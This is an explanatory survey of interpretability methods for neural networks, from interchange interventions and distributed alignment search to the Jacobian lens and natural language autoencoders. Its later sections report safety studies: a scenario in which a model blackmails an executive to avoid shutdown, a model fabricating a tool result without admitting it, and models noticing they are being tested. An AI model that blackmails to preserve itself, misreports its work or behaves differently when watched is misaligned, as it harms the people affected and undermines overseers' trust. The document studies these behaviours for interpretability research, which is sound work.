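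An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be [1, 3, 5] and the source [4, 5, 6]. The researcher first runs the algorithm on the source, where S₁ is 4 + 5 = 9. On the base, S₁ would normally be 1 + 3 = 4, but the researcher sets it to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14 instead of 4 + 5 = 9.

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by running it on the base and replacing L3's activation with the one from the source. If the network outputs 14, this is some evidence that L3 holds the partial sum.

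Other hypotheses about L3 predict other outputs. If L3 played no role, the output would stay at 9. If it held the complete sum, the output would be 15. The output would be 12 if L3 held only x (4 + 3 + 5) or if it held y + z (1 + 11). A single swap can therefore fit several hypotheses, so researchers use many pairs of inputs.

Causal abstraction, the relation that these swaps test for, also has a formal definition. Let N be the network, A the algorithm, and τ a function that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Then A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input x and every intervention i that the translation covers,

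τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)).

On the left side of the equation, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right side, they translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm. The equation resembles the one for world models, but it must also hold when someone changes the network's activations.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that an abstraction leaves things out through three operations. It can drop a variable, as the hypothesis above drops L2. It can merge several variables into one, for example by treating a block of neurons as a single partial sum. It can also merge values, so that many slightly different activations count as 9. The paper also describes ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders in these terms, which makes it easier to compare what each method assumes.

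Nobody can try every possible intervention on a large network. Interchange interventions use only activations that the network produces on some real input, and these have a definite translation. An activation recorded on [4, 5, 6] should stand for 9, whereas an arbitrary list of numbers has no agreed meaning. (The mixture of swapped and original activations may still be one that never occurs in normal use.)

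### Scoring the match

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two agree.

The made-up results below come from five swaps of L3. The algorithm's prediction is always the source's x + y plus the base's z.

| Base | Source | Output without the swap | Algorithm's prediction | Network's output | Match |
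|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 9 | 14 | 14 | yes |
| [2, 6, 1] | [3, 2, 8] | 9 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| [7, 1, 4] | [2, 9, 5] | 12 | 15 | 15 | yes |
| [5, 5, 2] | [8, 6, 1] | 12 | 16 | 12 | no |
| [3, 4, 9] | [1, 6, 2] | 16 | 16 | 16 | yes |

Four of the five outputs match, so the accuracy is 80%. But the last row is almost no evidence for the hypothesis, because the two inputs have the same partial sum and the output would have matched even if the network did not use L3. Without that row the accuracy is 75%. A test set full of such pairs can give a poor hypothesis a high accuracy, so a reader should check how often the algorithm predicts a change.

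A network can perform its task perfectly and still score badly on this measure, because it may use a different algorithm to reach the right answers. Researchers can also train a network to follow a particular algorithm through interchange intervention training, which adjusts the weights until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The methods below instead look for structure the network already has, without changing its weights.

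### Variables that don't line up with neurons

The adding example assumed that each variable has its own neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how that assumption can fail, using a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

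and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Only [1, 1] gets there, with a total of 1.88.

Suppose a researcher pairs x₁ with h₁, then takes [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source. Replacing x₁ in the algorithm with its source value gives 1 AND 1, which is true. In the network, h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, so the total is 1.54 and the network answers "false". The hypothesis seems to fail only because the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two inputs. If the researcher rotates the hidden layer back, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the network answers "true", and every other swap works too.

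In a large network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it. Let h_b and h_s be the activations on the base and the source, and let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The edited activation is

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

The product Rᵀh gives k coordinates of h, so the formula replaces the base activation's values along those k directions with the source's and leaves everything else unchanged. The variable is supposed to be in the subspace that these directions span.

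Training looks for the R that minimizes

Σ CE(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty that gets smaller as the network assigns more probability to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent changes only R. The researcher has to choose the layer, the token position and k, usually by trying several values, and should then measure accuracy on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

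Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Both (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) count as true, because both pairs match in the first and neither matches in the second. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With 16 hidden neurons and eight of the rotated dimensions in use, DAS reached 100% for this algorithm in the first layer, while a search through groups of ordinary neurons reached at most 60%. An algorithm that only remembers the first object and does everything else in the last step also solves the task perfectly, but DAS reached only about 52% for it in that layer, close to chance. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used for fitting.

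Even a perfect DAS score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. The researchers also trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace for whether one of the two differing words implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car", with 100% accuracy. By fitting another rotation inside that subspace, the researchers could divide it into parts for the identities of the two words, with 97% to 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored the words rather than the relation between them. The same attempt on the object-matching network reached only about 51%, so that network did seem to store whether the two objects were equal.

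### How Alpaca checks a price

In 2023 it was unclear whether the method would work on anything but small networks trained for one task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They told the model to answer yes if a price fell between two amounts and no otherwise, which it did correctly 85% of the time. Their version of DAS learned how many dimensions each variable needs, and found that each used 5% to 10% of the activation's dimensions.

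They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task:

| What the algorithm computes before answering | Best interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
| The range, as a single item | 72% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% |

With a random rotation, the two limit-checking algorithms scored around 50% and the others around 60%, since yes and no are the only plausible answers. Relative to these baselines, the gap between 86% and 72% is larger than it looks. The algorithm in the top row scores highest partly because it is the weakest hypothesis about the network. It also has to compare the price with the upper limit, but it does so in a final step that the test doesn't examine.

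Wu and colleagues then changed the task without refitting the map. A map fitted for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 scored 95% for prices between $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the two-limit score only to 83%. These checks matter because DAS can fit accidental patterns. On a model of the same size with random weights, DAS scored as high as 69%, but that map scored 0% under every change.

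The result supports limit-checking over the two alternative algorithms that Wu and colleagues considered, but it can't rule out algorithms that nobody proposed. The scores are also the highest found across many layers and token positions.

### Months, weekdays and ordinary addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. They had tested whether it instead starts at August and moves halfway around a circle of twelve, because language models arrange months and weekdays in circles.

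The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours, and gave it plain sums of numbers up to 100. When the question stayed within one cycle, the model was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. They then used DAS on each task separately to look for the starting point, the amount to add, and the answer.

The results for all three variables pointed to the MLP in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt. Just before this MLP, swapping the starting month or the amount to add produced the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work, reaching 100%. The MLP seems to take in the starting month and the amount to add, and output the answer. Plain addition showed a similar pattern at the same layer.

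This locates the computation, but an algorithm that moves around a circle would also need a starting point, an amount and an answer. To tell the algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions about months into plain addition prompts. If the model worked in a cycle of twelve, a question whose sum was 3 and another whose sum was 15 would leave the same result, since both lead to March. The copied activations instead made the model output different numbers, and never a month. The output was the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting some in which the model added an extra hundred and gave 114 instead of 14.

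Copying in the other direction also worked. When the researchers put the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks, and for months about as often as the model normally answers correctly. The researchers also copied activations into an addition prompt from month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October (10+20=30). The model still produced the correct sum in 63% of these swaps, so in those cases it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

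Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to individual neurons. In the layer 18 MLP, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, whose output fell largely inside the subspace that DAS had identified for the sum. Silencing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Silencing all the other neurons in the MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. Most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably omit some neurons that matter for those sums. The neurons important for months and weekdays were all among the 28.

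The neurons work in groups, and each group tracks the sum in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. These cycles suit base 10 and are much like those in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers. None of the groups uses a cycle of 7, 12 or 24. A neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of its input. In many of the 28 neurons, one reading responds to the starting point and the other to the amount to add. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points at the sum's position in that cycle. Two of the neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers silenced those two, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbors.

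The circles for months still appear at the token that names the month, and again at the last token around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Engels and colleagues had found that models use these circles to answer such questions, which is consistent with the circle supplying the starting month and a different mechanism doing the adding. But inferring the algorithm from the circle's shape would have been a mistake.

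The finding covers one model and questions about counting forward. How the model converts 14 to February is unknown. To steer the sum directly through its repeating components, the researchers had to make those components ten times their normal size, so the components may not carry the whole result.

### What to do with a middling score

If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or it could be a misleading description that often happens to predict the right output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this problem by using different algorithms for different inputs.

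Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then used DAS to look for seven quantities: each number, the sum of each pair, and the total. Through layer 4, they could find the three separate numbers. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, most hypotheses were partly accurate, and x + y did better than the other pairs, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y.

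The total scored 100% at every layer, but this is a trivial result. A hypothesis that mentions only the total makes no claim about intermediate steps, and a large enough subspace will always contain whatever determines the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a second number along with accuracy. The strength of a hypothesis is the share of inputs for which it proposes some intermediate step:

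strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial hypothesis ÷ all inputs).

To build a combined hypothesis, they test every pair of the 1,000 inputs in both directions, once for each candidate algorithm. They then set a minimum accuracy, such as 95%, and find the largest group of inputs on which each candidate reaches it. They assign the largest of these groups to its candidate and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. They assign any inputs that no candidate can handle to the trivial hypothesis.

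The gains from combining hypotheses were clearest on a task with 64 short logical formulas, such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). When perfect accuracy was required at layer 10, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the formulas, but one pair covered 75% and another covered 88%. When only 80% accuracy was required, single hypotheses already covered all the formulas, so combining them made no difference.

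The method chooses the groups by looking at which swaps succeed, so some of the improvement is bound to come from selection. A combined hypothesis is more convincing if the groups follow a rule that can be stated, such as that the network adds x and y first when x is small, because anyone can then test the rule on new inputs. If the groups have no apparent rule, the combination mostly records which inputs each algorithm happened to work on.

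### Causal scrubbing and the axiomatic approach

In an interchange intervention, researchers change something that should matter if the hypothesis is true and check whether the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced on the Alignment Forum in 2022, researchers replace everything that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is true and check whether the network still performs well.

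In the adding network, suppose the input is [1, 3, 5]. According to the hypothesis, L3 affects the output only through x + y, L1 affects it only through z, and L2 doesn't affect it. The researcher therefore replaces L3's activation with one from a random input that has the same x + y, such as [2, 2, 9]. L1's activation can come from any input with z = 5, such as [7, 1, 5], and L2's can come from any input at all. None of the hidden activations now come from [1, 3, 5], but if the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 9. In a deeper network, the researcher works backward from the output and makes these replacements at every step.

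The score compares the network's prediction loss after scrubbing with its normal loss and with the loss when outputs have no connection to inputs:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L_random − L_normal).

If the normal loss is 0.1, the random loss 2.1 and the scrubbed loss 0.5, the hypothesis recovers 1.6 ÷ 2.0, or 80%.

Scrubbing is good at revealing that a hypothesis has left something out, but much worse at revealing that it includes too much. Someone who claimed that L3 stores x and y separately would draw replacements only from inputs with the same x and y, and the output would again stay at 9. Calling everything relevant recovers 100% of the loss because it allows no replacements. An interchange intervention can catch the mistake about L3 because it shows that changing x there always changes y too. Scrubbing also averages the loss over many inputs, so improvements on some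 can hide damage on others.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose a set of axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrowing from methods for analyzing computer programs. They use one function, α, to translate activations into the algorithm's values, and another, γ, to translate those values back. The main axioms require both translations to work on nearly all inputs. For [1, 3, 5], α should translate the activations at L3 into 4. If the researcher then replaces those activations with γ(4), the network should still output 9.

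Palumbo and colleagues apply both requirements to the whole computation up to a given step, which shows whether small errors build up, and to each step separately, which shows where an error enters. Replacing an activation with one produced by γ is also, in one respect, a stricter test than copying an activation from another input. A copied activation may carry extra information that later layers use, but γ builds the activation from the algorithm's value alone, so anything missing from the hypothesis is also missing from the activation. They used the axioms to check an account of a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with two terms in each clause can be true. The account says that the network first splits the formula into clauses and then tries out possible truth values.

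### Which methods find variables best

All of these tests require a way to locate the algorithm's variables in the activations. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for doing this on the same models, algorithms and pairs of inputs. It scores most tasks by interchange intervention accuracy and uses only examples that the model answers correctly.

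In one task, the model answers multiple-choice science questions. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct choice and then looks up its letter. The researchers choose pairs of questions in which both the position and the letters differ. If the correct choice is fourth in the source, swapping the position should make the model give the base's fourth letter, whereas swapping the answer should make it give the source's correct letter. In another task, the model completes sentences about a city's country, continent or language. Half of the test prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not change.

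DAS competes with methods that choose from a fixed set of directions. These learn which directions to swap, but not the directions themselves. The set can be the activation's own coordinates, the directions that PCA finds, or the features of a publicly available sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline swaps the entire activation. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the average over layers followed by the best layer in parentheses:

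| Method | Letter of the answer | Position of the answer | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% (99%) | 74% (84%) | 54% (61%) |
| Chosen coordinates | 85% (100%) | 69% (82%) | 52% (61%) |
| Chosen PCA directions | 84% (100%) | 72% (83%) | 51% (57%) |
| Chosen autoencoder features | 74% (94%) | 55% (67%) | 51% (55%) |
| Entire activation | 68% (100%) | 47% (72%) | 48% (53%) |

DAS has the highest average in each column and did best on most of the benchmark's other variables. This is unsurprising because it is the only method that can adjust its directions to fit the algorithm. Its lead over chosen coordinates is often only a few points and sometimes disappears at the best layer. Even swapping everything easily locates the letter of the answer at some layer, so the position is a more informative test. No method found more than weak evidence of a variable for carrying the one in two-digit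 addition.

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's own coordinates and often did worse. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence against using autoencoders to locate variables the researcher has already specified. Autoencoders are also commonly used to suggest variables nobody had thought of, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well they do that.

A separate part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that produce a behavior. Testing each connection by swapping it is slow, so several methods estimate the effect from gradients. In the revised version of *MIB*, one of these methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did best on average. Exact swapping did not always beat the estimates, perhaps because it tests connections one at a time and misses what happens when several change together.

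*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported the results of an open competition on the benchmark. The only team in the contest for locating variables extended DAS in two ways. One version passed the rotated coordinates through a function that squashes large values, and the other also used a small MLP during training. In Llama, the squashing version averaged 84% for a city's continent, 70% for its country and 72% for its language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for ordinary DAS in the same evaluation. On multiple-choice questions, neither version gained more than about four points. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear map may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. Adding the MLP barely changed the scores, so the improvement didn't depend on the MLP's extra flexibility.

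## Translating activations into words

Researchers have to know what to look for before they map activations onto a game board or a calendar, because each covers only one subject. They can search more broadly with a vocabulary, which covers everything a language model can write about. Language models also have a built-in map from activations to words, although it works properly only at the last layer.

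### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

To choose the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row and the activation is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens does the same calculation with an activation from an earlier layer. It assumes that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer, which is roughly true near the end of the network but less true in earlier layers. The tuned lens first applies a linear map, fitted at each layer to make the readout match the model's eventual output. But if an activation contains "spider" and later layers will use it to produce "8", the best-fitting map may produce "8" rather than "spider".

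Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the fitted map with a measured one. They calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t alters the final activation at that position and at every later position t′. The result is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

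J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The readout for an activation h is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its last step. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The same calculation can turn a word into a direction at layer ℓ. If u is the word's row of W_U, its direction is v = J_ℓᵀu, and the dot product of v and h is the word's score before rescaling. Adding v to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word now or later in the text.

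Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "sun" and (0, 1) for "rain". The Jacobian has the rows (0.5, −1) and (1, 0) in one context, and (−0.5, −1) and (1, 0) in another. Raising the first coordinate raises the score for "rain" in both contexts, but it raises the score for "sun" in the first and lowers it in the second. The opposite effects on "sun" cancel in the average, J_ℓ, which has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). For h = (3, 1), J_ℓ h is (−1, 3), so the top word is "rain". The logit lens applies the output vectors directly to (3, 1), so its top word is "sun". The same scores can be computed from each word's direction at this layer, which is (1, 0) for "rain" and (0, −1) for "sun". The products of these directions with h are 3 and −1.

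In one of three invited responses published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why the J-lens works better than the tuned lens. The tuned lens is fitted, so it picks up whatever later layers usually compute from an activation. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation already holds. Nanda also notes that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later tokens, since versions limited to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

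The J-lens can identify only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". The readout also doesn't show how words relate to each other, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to phrases by deriving a direction from each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. The method generates candidates partly from the source text, so a good answer might depend little on the activation. To check for this, it keeps the candidates fixed, swaps in a different activation and tests whether the ranking changes.

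### Swapping one word for another

A word in the readout might only mirror a decision made elsewhere in the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test for it, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words inside the activation. They put the two word directions in the columns of a matrix V, find the activation's coordinates c along them, and set

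h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. In the example above, h is −1 times the "sun" direction plus 3 times the "rain" direction. After the exchange it is (−1, −3), and the top word is "sun". In a real model, everything outside those two directions stays the same.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

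### A theory of the brain as the reference

Gurnee and colleagues then compared these word directions with a second outside structure, global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the specialized processes can read.

The researchers had chosen the word directions for one property of a workspace, that its contents can be put into words. They tested for the others mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

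| Property | Experiment | Result | Changes activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to pick an item, such as a sport, then swap its choice before it answers | The new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials | Yes |
| Control on request | Ask the model to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | Requested concepts appeared in a substantial share of trials, and almost never without the request | No |
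| Reasoning | Swap the unstated middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials | Yes |
| Flexible use | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in different kinds of question | 76 of 192 answers changed as predicted, or 101 with a double-strength swap | Yes |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | Answers about the language changed, but the model continued the passage in Spanish | Yes |
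| Limited capacity | Count the active word directions | About 25 at a time, with at most 10% of the activation's variance | No |
| Broadcast | Measure how strongly the next MLP amplifies word directions | Up to about 10 times as strongly as random directions | No |
| Sudden entry | Blend the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions | Early layers followed the blend, but from 38% of the way through the network, activations jumped to one country or the other | Yes, at the input |

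The J-lens selects directions that affect what the model writes, so its success on report partly follows from its design. The reasoning result is more surprising because the middle step never appears in the output.

Other directions might work just as well, so the researchers also built concept vectors without the J-lens. They averaged activations from prompts about each concept, then split the resulting vector into a part made of word directions and a remainder. In the two-step questions, the word part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder gave that answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the relevant word directions from changing in response. The remainder therefore seems to act mostly through the word directions.

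On the report task, the corresponding figures were 59% for the word part and 5% for the remainder. But the researchers had scaled both parts to the same size, so these figures compare how strong an effect the directions have at equal size, not how much each contributes in normal operation.

The selectivity experiments show a model using the same information in two ways. A model must track line length to know where to break a line. When the model simply continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The line-length test used eleven passages, and the Spanish-text test used eight.

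The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

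Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic", as the theory would suggest. But they can't predict which tasks will need the word directions, and they suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on these directions. Under that definition, the prediction that automatic tasks bypass the workspace could never fail.

### Where the comparison is weakest

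Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, consider the finding a landmark. But in their first draft they objected that the paper hadn't shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. They proposed presenting inputs of graded strength and looking for a jump, which the blending experiment later found. This match deserves more weight than most of the others because the theorists had said beforehand what to look for. Still, the whole activation also jumps, only somewhat less quickly than the part along the word directions, so the effect isn't specific to the proposed workspace.

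They also tested deliberate avoidance. The model read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it failed to avoid France about five times as often.

Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between the brain and a transformer. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once per token. Their theory also predicts specialized workspace neurons, but the word directions share ordinary neurons with everything else.

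Capacity is harder to compare. Human working memory typically holds three or four items, far fewer than 25, but several word directions may describe a single idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, and one or two at a single layer. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out that the count could also be too low, because the J-lens misses concepts that don't have their own token.

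Butlin and colleagues divide the paper's conclusion into three claims. They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They see signs of the second, that these representations form a unified stream with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects, but aren't convinced. The strongest claim is that this stream has the full structure of a global workspace, including separate specialized modules that all receive its contents. The paper doesn't show such modules, and without them it is unclear what broadcasting would mean. Butlin and colleagues add that they would expect the J-lens to pick out influential directions, so their wide influence doesn't show that these directions share a mechanism.

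There is some evidence for a shared mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues found a small group of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that copy word directions especially faithfully. To test these heads, they added a word direction while the model read a prompt, then asked the model to identify the added concept. Disabling the heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive, because the heads' scores are averages and each head might carry only some of the words.

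None of this settles whether the models have subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain.

Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory and that the J-lens partly reveals it, but he gives no firm opinion on the comparison with the brain. He writes that the theory led to useful predictions, but that such results are easy to overinterpret after the fact. Gurnee and colleagues find that several of their results also fit attention schema theory, a rival account of consciousness, so those results are weak evidence for any one theory.

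Nanda's team also tried to repeat the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests of report and control on request partly worked, as did swaps between languages. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the replication had mistakes or the model is weaker.

On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step. This matters because the "Paris" direction might be little more than the "France" direction plus a general direction for capital cities, so swapping France could change the answer even if the model doesn't use France as a step. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Claude and found that swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works in two steps. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to show the difference.

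The J-lens also helped with safety testing. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for these and related words. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but doubts its size, because removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write such words, and writing them could change what it does next.

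### Descriptions in full sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs instead of a list of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built its two components, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a request to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a token would normally go. It does not receive the text that produced the activation. The reconstructor then computes a prediction of the activation, ĥ, from the description alone.

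Training reduces the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the R² used for probes, applied to a whole activation.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in the text. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could recover the activation.

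A high FVE means that the description contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to recover most of the activation, but a person may still not be able to understand it. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The finished autoencoders don't seem to rely on a hidden code, because paraphrasing their descriptions, shuffling the points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

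A high FVE also does not prove that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining it. Suppose the verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever a text concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to treat his name as a sign of the dynasty and recover the activation well, even if none of the texts mention him.

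Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed similar errors. For one text about Korean historical records, the description cited a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

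More training doesn't solve the problem of false claims, whose rate stayed roughly flat in the original study. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims about the text increased as reconstruction improved. It proposes a modified version, Flow-NLA, that limits the increase. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, checking whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. A claim that passes both checks may still not describe what the model goes on to compute.

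Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing a description of an activation could change the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that it normally ended with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the rhyme then ended with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

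A second edit is more informative because it doesn't name the desired output. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually answered with an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than adding a random vector did. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

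### Is the verbalizer reading or guessing?

Even a true description of an activation may reveal nothing beyond what the prompt already shows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this by giving the verbalizer the original text and the question, but no activation. If a task requires information that only the activation holds, performance should then fall. On some existing tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing.

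Natural language autoencoders withhold the prompt from the verbalizer, but this only partly solves the problem. An activation contains a lot of information about the text before it, and the descriptions sometimes quote that text word for word. A capable verbalizer could recover the gist of the prompt and infer the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations. The evaluations can therefore be used to compare autoencoders, but not to show that the descriptions reveal anything that couldn't be inferred from the text.

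A better test uses information that the prompt doesn't contain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes two such tests, one that adds a vector for one of 58 concepts to the model's activations and one that uses models trained to keep a secret word. The paper also compares its work with a study by Hu and Greenblatt, who looked for the intermediate steps in math problems that a model answered without written reasoning. Math is a weaker test because a verbalizer that recovers the problem might then solve it on its own.

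In another of the paper's tests, the researchers give a Qwen model a clerical task with a broken tool and keep the cases in which the model makes up a result without admitting it. A grader then checks whether the descriptions suggest that the model knows the result is false. The scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers don't use them to compare versions of the method.

Descriptions of what a model believes, such as whether it is being tested, are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions saying the model believed it was being tested were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less common when the evaluations were made more realistic. Both comparisons change the text, so a verbalizer that was guessing from the text would show the same pattern. They also steered the model toward or away from a representation of being tested,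 and the descriptions changed accordingly, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. This is better evidence that the verbalizer reads the activation, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model held the belief.

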